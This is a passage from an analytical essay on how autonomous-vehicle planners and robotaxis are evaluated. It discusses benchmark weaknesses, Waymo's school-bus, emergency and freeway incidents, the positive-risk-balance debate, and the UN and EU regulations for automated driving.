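A measure can also become less useful without anyone trying to exploit it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* compares a planner called Plan-R1 after imitation training with the same planner after further reinforcement learning. The nuPlan score, progress and peak jerk all rose. Since nuPlan's comfort term depends only on whether the car stays within set limits, stronger jolts within those limits don't lower the score. The average value of the driving-direction gate also fell, from 0.989 to 0.980 with replayed traffic, but this change could be due to chance.

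Omissions from a score also affect how developers train their software. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained TransFuser++ to imitate an expert program that slowed down early for pedestrians who were still partly hidden behind parked vehicles. They changed the expert so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from the pedestrian. Models trained on the new examples hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, probably because the pedestrian was now visible when the expert braked. The driving score has no comfort term, so it could not have shown whether the later, sharper braking made the ride rougher for passengers.

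Some trade-offs in a merged score are sensible, despite Goodhart's law. Knox and colleagues distinguish measures of what people want from measures of behaviour that usually goes with it. People want both low fuel costs and few collisions, and with the right weights a car can sensibly use more fuel to avoid a crash. But people don't value staying in the centre of the lane for its own sake, so rewarding it can make the driving worse.

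### What a high score predicts

Researchers test planners in two ways. An open-loop test compares the path the software plans with the path a human driver took, without letting the software control the car. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports that most entries in its public challenge did well in the open-loop test and much worse in the closed-loop ones. A planner that predicts human paths well may therefore be unable to recover from its own small errors.

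Even a good closed-loop score does not guarantee that the software responds to what is on the road. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models that take camera images and text as input. The text gave the car's current motion, its recent path and its navigation goal. They also trained a version without any images, and tested all versions on nuPlan scenarios over three seconds:

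| Input | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Text only | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images only | 79.19 | 6.58% |

The model without images scored as well as the one with them. When the researchers gave the full model images of a contradictory scene, its score fell only to 92.27. In most three-second stretches of driving, the car can continue much as before, so the average hardly depends on the few moments when it must react to something new. A model without images can therefore score well even though it would hit a person who stepped into the car's path.

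Traffic in a simulator can also favour one kind of planner. nuPlan's reactive traffic uses a simple car-following formula that adjusts each vehicle's speed to the one in front. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced it with traffic controlled by a model that had learned from real recordings:

| Driver | Simple traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 |
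| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 |

The rule-based planner beat the human replay by almost 16 points with the original traffic but fell slightly behind it with the learned traffic. On a set of difficult scenarios, Diffusion-Planner went from 6 points behind PDM-Closed to 8 points ahead. Peng and colleagues suspect that one reason for the change is that PDM-Closed benefited from the original traffic's simplified behaviour, since both use the same car-following formula.

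Their own benchmark probably helps a replayed human driver and planners that drive like one. Only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react to it, and they imitate recorded traffic. The rest replay their recorded movements. The comparison shows that the ranking depends on the simulated traffic, but it doesn't show which ranking would hold on a real street.

The same driving can score far lower on a longer route. TransFuser++ scored 84.2 on Bench2Drive, where each route is about 150 metres long, and at most 5.1 on the validation routes, which average over 12 kilometres. At the estimated factor of 0.43 per kilometre, a car that completes a 150-metre route would score about 88. Most of the difference could therefore come from multiplying penalties over a longer distance, even if the car drove equally well on both. Bench2Drive also uses towns that were in the software's training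 data. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left the test town out of the training data for their later model, PlanT 2.0, its score on the validation routes fell by more than half.

The same model scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, but Gerstenecker and colleagues found that it was poor at identifying obstacles in its way. It steered correctly around roadworks in its own lane, but when the researchers moved them to the opposite lane, it swerved as if they were still in its way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it didn't react. CARLA's roadworks always look alike, so a planner can score well by reacting to the cones.

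These studies compare simulated tests only with each other. Before relying on a benchmark, a regulator would need to know how its scores relate to the crash rates of cars on real roads. For now, a high benchmark score is a reason to continue testing a planner, but only weak evidence that it is safe to use.

### Scores that reward imitation

nuPlan measures progress against the distance a human driver covered, and some scores go further and reward a car for being where the human was. Hajieghrary and colleagues examined a set of 25 driving rules that included two of this kind. The stricter one allows a deviation of 2.4 metres from the human's recorded position at the same moment. At 36 km/h, a car that follows exactly the same path a quarter of a second earlier is 2.5 metres ahead and breaks the rule.

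A replay of the human driver gets 100% on these two rules however badly the human drove. Hajieghrary and colleagues show that the difference between the human's total score C* and a planner's total C is

C* − C = Σ w·(100 − c) + Σ w·(c* − c)

where w is a rule's weight, and c* and c are the human's and the planner's compliance with it. The first sum covers the rules about matching the recording, and the second covers all the others. The first sum, which they call the imitation premium, can never be negative. A planner that drives better than the human can therefore score lower.

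They give the example of an empty two-lane road where the recorded driver uses one lane and the planner uses the other, at the same speed and just as smoothly. Both obey every ordinary rule equally well, but the planner scores lower because its position differs from the recorded driver's. A robotaxi that safely passed a double-parked van would also score lower if the recorded driver had waited behind the van.

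Hajieghrary and colleagues' own planner almost matched the human replay on 16 safety and traffic rules but scored 10.1 percentage points lower on the two imitation rules. The planner lost to the human replay in 44 of 150 scenes and won in 32 when they averaged all 25 rules, but lost in 30 and won in 34 when they counted only the 16 safety and traffic rules.

They had an interest in this result because it favours their planner. The second count also leaves out seven rules about the car's own motion, including jerk, on which the planner did slightly worse than the human. However, the algebra holds for any planner whenever the imitation rules have any weight. Giving more weight to high-priority rules reduced the planner's overall deficit from 1.04 to 0.41 points.

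Similarity to a human driver can still be worth measuring because other road users find familiar driving easier to predict. *Towards learning-based planning* raises the opposite concern, that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving and may rank a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road above one that drives like a person. It calls for more detailed metrics for particular scenarios. Measuring whether other drivers had to brake would address this concern better than measuring the distance to one recorded car, whose driver could have been driving badly.

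### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is to report how often a planner fails outright. Peng and colleagues add two figures to the nuPlan score: the share of runs that score above zero, and the share in which every main measure is above half its maximum. On the difficult scenarios, Diffusion-Planner had a higher average score than PlanTF, another learned planner (75.7 against 73.4), and more runs above zero (84% against 79%). But PlanTF exceeded half the maximum on every main measure in 67% of runs, compared with 65% for Diffusion-Planner. A developer who wants few serious failures would choose Diffusion-Planner, while one who wants consistent quality might choose PlanTF.

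Ranking the rules also helps. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four of their planner's priority tiers the same weight, its average compliance with the safety and traffic rules fell from 0.04 points below the human replay to 0.91 points below. Raising all the weights equally did not help, which suggests that the better result came from the order. However, a ranking is limited by the rules it contains, and 12 of the 25 rules in the tests, including those on stop signs and pedestrian crossings, had no term of their own in the planner.

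Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend reporting imitation separately from safety and traffic rules. With separate figures, anyone could also have seen that the best entries on CARLA were stopping early, completing less than a fifth of the route. If one release has fewer collisions and another has fewer red-light violations, someone must still weigh these results to decide which release to put on the road, but that person can give reasons and others can dispute them.

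Developers could instead learn the weights from people by showing them pairs of trips and asking which is better. Knox and colleagues point out that people often find this easier than scoring each trip, and that the tests in their paper work just as well on a learned reward. The method suits judgments of courtesy and comfort, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how long to wait behind a van. However, the raters in Jahangirova and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about short clips of driving, so the learned weights may depend on whom the developer asks.

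Asking people to compare pairs of driving clips is much less suitable for deciding how much risk to accept. A car that crashes once every 100,000 kilometres would look the same as one that crashes once every 400,000 kilometres in almost any pair of clips. People would see the difference if asked directly about crash rates, but their answers would then set a threshold for acceptable risk that no clip could have shown them.

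## What good averages leave unspecified

Suppose a company reports its metrics separately and beats human drivers on all of them. Those results are enough to call its driving acceptable only if the metrics cover everything that matters, good results can make up for bad ones, past results predict future ones, and it makes no difference who gets hurt.

Waymo's record is the best available test, since the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars also drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a blackout, held up an ambulance and entered closed motorway lanes, with hardly any effect on the crash rate.

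### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so that children can cross the road. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove round its front and along its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had no reports of a crash, and Waymo's cars had by then driven over 100 million miles.

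Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. They had not caused this problem until a release that August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car would then stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the way, and drive on, although the law required it to stay stopped.

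Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after it had updated them all. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. A rulebook could have included this priority in advance if someone had thought of the conflict.

The cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also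 passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The Waymo did well by the usual metrics because it didn't crash and got a response to its request for help.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a student was crossing the road when the car started moving again.

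A crash rate was unlikely to reveal this danger. Even if one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, there would be a 97.5% chance of no collision in 25 passes. When Waymo announced the recall, Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quoted the company's claim that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is good evidence about the overall risk to pedestrians, but it does not settle whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

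Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on this behaviour would not settle the question either. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. If robotaxis passed one stopped bus in 500 and human drivers passed one in 200, the robotaxis would have the lower rate, but each pass would still be illegal.

### A blackout and an ambulance

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled in the streets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions that the cars had to come off the road. California already required drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its software follows this rule but sometimes sends a confirmation request to a remote worker, and that the blackout caused a surge in these requests.

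If 800 cars each send one question at the same moment, and 40 people each take 30 seconds to answer one, the last car waits ten minutes. On an ordinary day the same staff might answer almost at once, so the average wait over a year would look excellent. The crash rate would look no worse, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. The fleet lacked a fleet-wide rule, for example that no car may block a lane for more than two minutes while it waits for an answer.

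Waymo vehicles stalled in large numbers again on 4 July 2026 and contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for automated cars during emergencies and major events.

A stalled car is most dangerous when it blocks an emergency crew. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got in and moved the car. A death caused by a late ambulance does not appear in any robotaxi's crash record. A long-standing explicit rule requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles, and in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the industry to demand that its cars stop interfering with responders.

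California has since adopted regulations that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated cars may not enter and must leave if already inside, according to Sierra Daily News. Human drivers would not need this rule. An official can check compliance from the cars' positions, without waiting for enough data to calculate a rate. But the rule applies only after an official declares a zone, so it doesn't help the first ambulance to arrive.

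Rules about emergency scenes can have gaps too. One of two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The sensible requirement "Obey police hand signals" doesn't specify how long a signal remains valid once the car can no longer see the officer.

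### Passengers in trouble

Yarin and Anand, who used to work on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called the emergency services about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out of the car. Elsewhere, teenagers hung out of the windows of a moving robotaxi, which kept driving. When there is a threat outside, a robotaxi that stops and connects the passenger to customer support may leave that passenger trapped.

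A human driver would have noticed most of these things, but a driver can also endanger passengers. Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many passengers, especially women, feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. The crash rate omits this benefit too, so it is unclear whether a measure of everything that happens to passengers would favor robotaxis or taxis. Yarin and Anand build safety products for a living, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but the emergency calls are real, and no crash metric counts them.

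### Positive risk balance

People who accept all these incidents as the price of a safer car usually rely on some form of positive risk balance, the view that an automated car is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than the driving it replaces. In symbols, the condition is

Σ s(j)·f_A(j) < Σ s(j)·f_H(j)

where f_A(j) is how often automated cars cause harm of type j per mile, f_H(j) is the same for human drivers, and s(j) is the weight given to that harm. An ethics commission appointed by the German government adopted a version of this in 2017, but as a minimum. It considered automated cars unjustifiable unless they promised to reduce harm, which leaves room for further conditions.

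The best argument for treating the balance as sufficient is that delay leads to deaths. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about six more injury crashes a week, based on the rates Waymo now reports for its cars and its human benchmark. Anyone who wants to take the fleet off the road because of how it drives around school buses has to explain why those injuries matter less.

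A regulator can also restrict part of a service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and that the company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Suppose a pause at school-bus times would have affected 2% of the fleet's miles, or 280,000 miles, over the seven weeks in which Waymo received the 12 citations. Human drivers would have had about 0.9 more injury crashes than Waymo over that distance. Assuming the citations cover all the illegal passes, a pause would have prevented more injuries than it caused only if each pass had more than a 7% chance of hurting somebody.

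The case for leaving the cars on the road is less clear once injuries are weighted by severity, because many of the extra crashes would be minor. If people consider hitting a child as bad as 50 average injury crashes, the 7% falls to about 0.14%, and nobody knows whether the true risk of passing a bus is above or below that. The answer depends on s(j), a value judgement that driving data cannot supply.

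### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that a lower total can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. In this invented example, the figures are deaths per 10 billion miles:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 35 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The automated cars reduce total deaths by 20% and pass the test that weights all deaths equally, but they kill 50% more pedestrians and cyclists. These people did not choose to ride in the cars and may not benefit from the trip.

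Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians as a whole. A regulator could also require an improvement for every group separately, which would rule out the example in the table. But the smaller the group, the longer it takes to prove an improvement. Even if human drivers killed a child at a school bus once every billion miles, a fleet would need to drive three billion miles without such a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. At two million miles a week this would take 29 years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

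Averages also count a child's injury the same as any other. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In the company's statistics this is one injury crash, the same as a passenger's sore neck after a rear-end collision. The injury rate doesn't show whether the car should already have been driving more slowly on that street.

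Koopman's other objection concerns negligent driving that causes no crash. A person who runs a red light at an empty junction has broken the law, and ten years of careful driving is no defence. Koopman wants computers held to the same standard, so a fleet's good average should not excuse a manoeuvre that would be negligent for a human driver. On this view, the Austin robotaxi was wrong to pass the bus, even though the child boarding it was unharmed and five other vehicles did the same.

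This objection is stronger than the one about shifted risk, because it still holds when the statistics improve. It is also compatible with the argument about delay, since a city can fine a company for each illegal pass, or a regulator can order a repair, while the cars go on preventing crashes elsewhere. The argument about delay is a good reason not to ban a safer fleet entirely, but it is a poor defence of a particular behaviour that the company could fix.

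### A good record on different roads

Waymo's first 100 million miles contained no sign of the school bus problem, because the software release that caused it came afterwards. The record was also little use for predicting how the cars would perform on motorways, where the company began carrying passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025.

By June 2026 Waymo had recalled its software because the cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise the zone or wrongly put avoiding other hazards first. As with the school buses, part of the defect was that the software prioritised one sensible aim over another in the wrong situation.

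The problem came back that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a Waymo also tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. Waymo then withdrew from motorways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, with the remedy still unfinished.

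The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true. If each of the 11 closed-lane incidents had carried a 24% risk of a collision, there would have been a 5% chance of no collisions. Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show that driving into a construction zone is safe, and the department acted without waiting for a crash.

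ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that, before returning to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The department's requirement covers particular behaviours, as a traditional specification does, so a low crash rate will not be enough to end the ban.

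Waymo's injury-crash rate was still far below its human benchmark after a year of new software, so the averages have predicted the overall rate quite well, though not each behaviour that contributes to it.

### A new metric for every failure

The natural repair is to add a metric each time something goes wrong. For the failures above, the list might begin like this:

| Failure | New metric | What someone has to define |
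|---|---|---|
| Passing a school bus | Illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses | When a bus counts as stopped for children |
| Stalling in a blackout | Minutes of blocked traffic per car | How long a car may wait for remote help |
| Holding up an ambulance | Seconds of delay per encounter | When a car is in the way |
| Entering a closed lane | Entries per 1,000 closures met | What marks a lane as closed |
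| Leaving a passenger without help | Minutes until a person responds | Which signs of distress require a response |

Yarin and Anand recommend something similar for passengers. They want the industry to agree on precise names for the different harms so that companies can count them, because a company cannot show that it has reduced a harm it has not named.

The last column of the table is the beginning of a specification. NHTSA had to write part of it when it asked Waymo for its school bus incidents. Its definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or just finishing, and passing while the stop arm is out. The agency needed this list so that Waymo would count every incident, but a tester could also use it to pass or fail a single manoeuvre. If the acceptance threshold is zero, the metric and the rule forbid the same behaviour.

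With a threshold above zero, the metric still permits some illegal passes, which may be realistic for a learned system that occasionally fails to recognise a bus. Whether or not the threshold is zero, the list has become a partial specification. It grows one failure at a time, mostly after the failures have happened, whereas Becker and colleagues worked out the hazards of their brake on paper. A developer can at least test the next release against the existing definitions before it reaches the road.

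The more metrics a regulator tests, the more likely a good fleet is to fail one by chance. With 50 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of failing a fleet that is good enough, the fleet has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Making each test more lenient reduces the false alarms but lets more real problems through. Merging the metrics into one score brings back the trade-offs between them. Goodhart's law also applies to every metric. For example, a company could reduce ambulance delays by keeping its cars out of the districts that call ambulances most often.

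Identifying a failure also does not fix it. Waymo's cars passed school buses and entered construction zones after recalls for both. In May 2026 the company also recalled software that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In November it paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An extra metric is most useful for repeated failures like these. A monthly rate of illegal passes per stopped bus could have given NHTSA an early indication of whether the December recall had worked.

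More metrics can therefore close a gap when people know about the failure, it happens often enough to measure, and recordings from the car or another source show it. A citywide blackout doesn't meet all these conditions because it may happen only once in several years. A developer would learn more from a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars request help at once than from waiting for enough blackouts to calculate a rate.

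Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Koopman suggests counting surprises, meaning events that reveal a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operational design domain, rather than ordinary programming errors. If engineers look carefully and surprises become rarer, fewer will probably turn up in the near future. The metric is clever because nobody has to name the failures beforehand. A regulator can use it to tell that a list is still far from complete, but not to identify the missing entries, and one of them may be a failure that is unacceptable the first time it happens.

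No one can use a metric to decide how many sore necks are as bad as an injured child, or whether pedestrians may face more risk so that passengers face less. Waymo's engineers also couldn't work out from a count of illegal passes what the car in Austin should have done after the worker in Michigan answered "No". They need a rule for that, perhaps one requiring the car to stay put while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers.

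## Reference drivers and safety cases in regulation

Regulators have to decide whether to allow automated cars before anyone knows all the rules the cars will need. On 24 June 2026, governments at the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for these cars. The regulations describe good driving in general terms, take a competent and careful human driver as the standard, and set no numerical limit on crashes. Each manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that its cars meet that standard.

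### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules in two versions because countries approve cars differently. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, works with either system, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

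The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list twelve parties that voted for the global regulation, including the United States, China and the European Union, and three that abstained. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The draft regulation's central principle is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley quotes some of the draft's more specific requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The car must also detect and respond to anything relevant to its driving, and try to reduce the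 severity of any collision it cannot avoid. These requirements are still general, as is the wording on disruption to traffic.

The sentence about collisions applies to each trip, so a single collision that the car causes violates it, however good the fleet's record. But a tester first has to decide what "cause" means. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and the driver behind hits it, both arguably caused the crash.

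The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, objects that no driving system could meet an absolute ban, because sensors get blocked and other road users behave unpredictably. It wants regulators to require the absence of unreasonable risk instead. That would be easier to achieve, but a collision that the car caused could then be acceptable if the rate of such collisions were low enough.

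Some definitions are still under discussion. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

Regulators have several reasons not to set a numerical threshold. Regulation 185 covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries, and a crash limit that suits a motorway lorry would not suit a city shuttle. There is no agreed way to measure how safe a careful driver is, and the Alliance calls this an active area of research. A regulator also cannot check a crash rate until the cars have driven enough miles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

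### What the manufacturer has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole car into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. According to Sidley, the UN draft requires a manufacturer to show that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for the conditions in which it will drive. Any remaining risk must be below the level considered unreasonable.

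Rules and metrics can both support the argument in a safety case. For example, a manufacturer could use the quantitative risk norm to define an acceptable risk, the RSS proof to support a claim about following distance, and an earlier release's crash record to support a claim about its testing. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. An authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests if it isn't convinced.

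The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling safety from development until after the cars are on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. An auditor can establish that a company has a procedure for finding false assumptions, and perhaps that its staff follow it, but not that they have found every false assumption. The Alliance says that regulating a process "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The Alliance has an interest in less paperwork, but the criticism is fair, since a company can follow its procedures carefully and still build a car that drives badly.

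Monitoring after launch partly protects against this. Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. Each car must also record safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The reporting rules raise the old problem of which events count. The Alliance complains that an injury needing "medical attention" could be one for which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also criticises a threshold based on towing, because minor damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing reporting order.

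### Safety performance indicators

A safety case depends on assumptions that can turn out to be false once the cars are in service. The safety standard UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which are metrics with thresholds used to test whether particular claims in the safety case still hold.

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis will illegally pass at most one in 10,000 school buses that have their stop arms out. Whenever the software sees a stopped bus but no extended arm, it asks a remote worker before passing. The claim rests on three assumptions:

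| Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The software misses at most 1 in 1,000 extended arms | Missed arms per stopped bus |
| Remote workers wrongly approve at most 1 in 10 of these cases | Wrong approvals per missed arm |
| The workers' errors are no more common when the arm is hard to see | Wrong approvals in low sun, rain and darkness |

In its first month, the fleet meets 5,000 school buses with their stop arms out. Engineers replay the recordings and find that the software missed 12 of the arms. The first assumption allows an average of only five misses, and if it were true, the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.5%. The company now has to revise the safety case, even if no car has passed a bus illegally. If its workers were as reliable as it assumed, there would still be a 28% chance of no illegal passes despite the 12 misses.

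The company could improve the detection software, show that its workers make fewer mistakes than it had assumed, or stop operating near school buses until it has done one of the first two. A crash rate would give it no reason to do any of these. But the indicator works only if somebody can find the stop arms the car missed. The car's own software can't count them, so engineers need a slower and more accurate program to check the recordings, or footage from cameras on the buses.

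The third assumption could fail because the remote worker sees the bus through the car's own cameras, so glare that hides the arm from the software may hide it from the worker too. If workers approved half of the missed cases instead of a tenth, the fleet would pass five times as many buses, even if the software met its own target exactly.

The European Commission uses the term more broadly, for any metric that monitors the safety of automated cars in operation. In October 2026 it presented UN experts with a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of everyday American drivers. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers tested how well different measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. The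 lower score for time to collision fits its known weakness when cars follow each other closely at the same speed.

A score of 0.883 is good enough to compare fleets but not to judge single events. For example, a measure with this score might flag 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of the others. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one in 2,500 flagged stretches does. The study used human drivers, whose crashes may have different warning signs from those of an automated car.

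### A careful driver as a formula

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, forbids the car from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation specifies how quickly and how hard a careful model driver brakes. When a vehicle in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s².

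For the automated car, the regulation uses a simpler formula. The car must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if

TTC > v_rel / (2 · 6) + 0.35

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane. The difference in speed is v_rel, in metres per second, and the 6 is the car's assumed braking in m/s². The 0.35 seconds allow for the car's response and for the brakes to take full effect.

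*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles such as shuttles and robotaxis, has a similar formula with a time of 0.25 seconds. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the formula uses a lower braking value of 2.4 m/s² and a shorter time of 0.16 seconds.

The table gives the shortest time to collision, in seconds, at which each driver or vehicle would have to avoid the crash. For the model driver, it assumes that a vehicle 1.9 metres wide moves sideways at 1 m/s out of a lane 3.5 metres wide.

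| Difference in speed | 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model driver in Regulation 157 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Automated car under Regulation 157 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EU vehicle, passengers belted | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| EU vehicle, passengers standing | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

At these speeds, an automated car with belted passengers has to avoid some crashes that the model driver could not. At a speed difference of 40 km/h, Regulation 157 requires the car to cope with a gap of 14 metres, while the model driver needs 16 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers does not have to avoid every crash that the model driver would avoid, because hard braking could throw its passengers to the floor. A regulator settled this conflict between two groups of people by choosing a braking rate.

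A tester can check these limits on a track, and every manufacturer knows them in advance. However, the model driver covers only three motorway situations: a vehicle cutting in, a vehicle ahead moving aside to reveal an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead braking. It does not cover a robotaxi behind a double-parked van, for example.

The model also takes the car's speed as given. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. With the model driver's reactions and braking, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 40 km/h but only 13 metres from 25 km/h. At 40 km/h the model would class the collision as unavoidable, although a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the van. This limitation matters for crashes like the one in Santa Monica, where a Waymo struck a child near a school.

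The new UN rules allow a broader comparison. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that distinguishes two ways of applying the careful-driver standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One compares the car with a reference driver. The other is based on behaviour, which could mean listing what careful drivers do, such as slowing down where a child might be hidden, and testing whether the car does the same.

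A later draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows a manufacturer to use either approach or both, with no presumption that one is better. The manufacturer must explain its choice and select any data on human drivers appropriately. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance. Regulation 185 may already be in force by then.

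### One death in ten million hours

The European Union's 2022 regulation gives a number for overall risk only in a footnote, which suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation" that regulators and manufacturers "could" consider when a system enters the market. A manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

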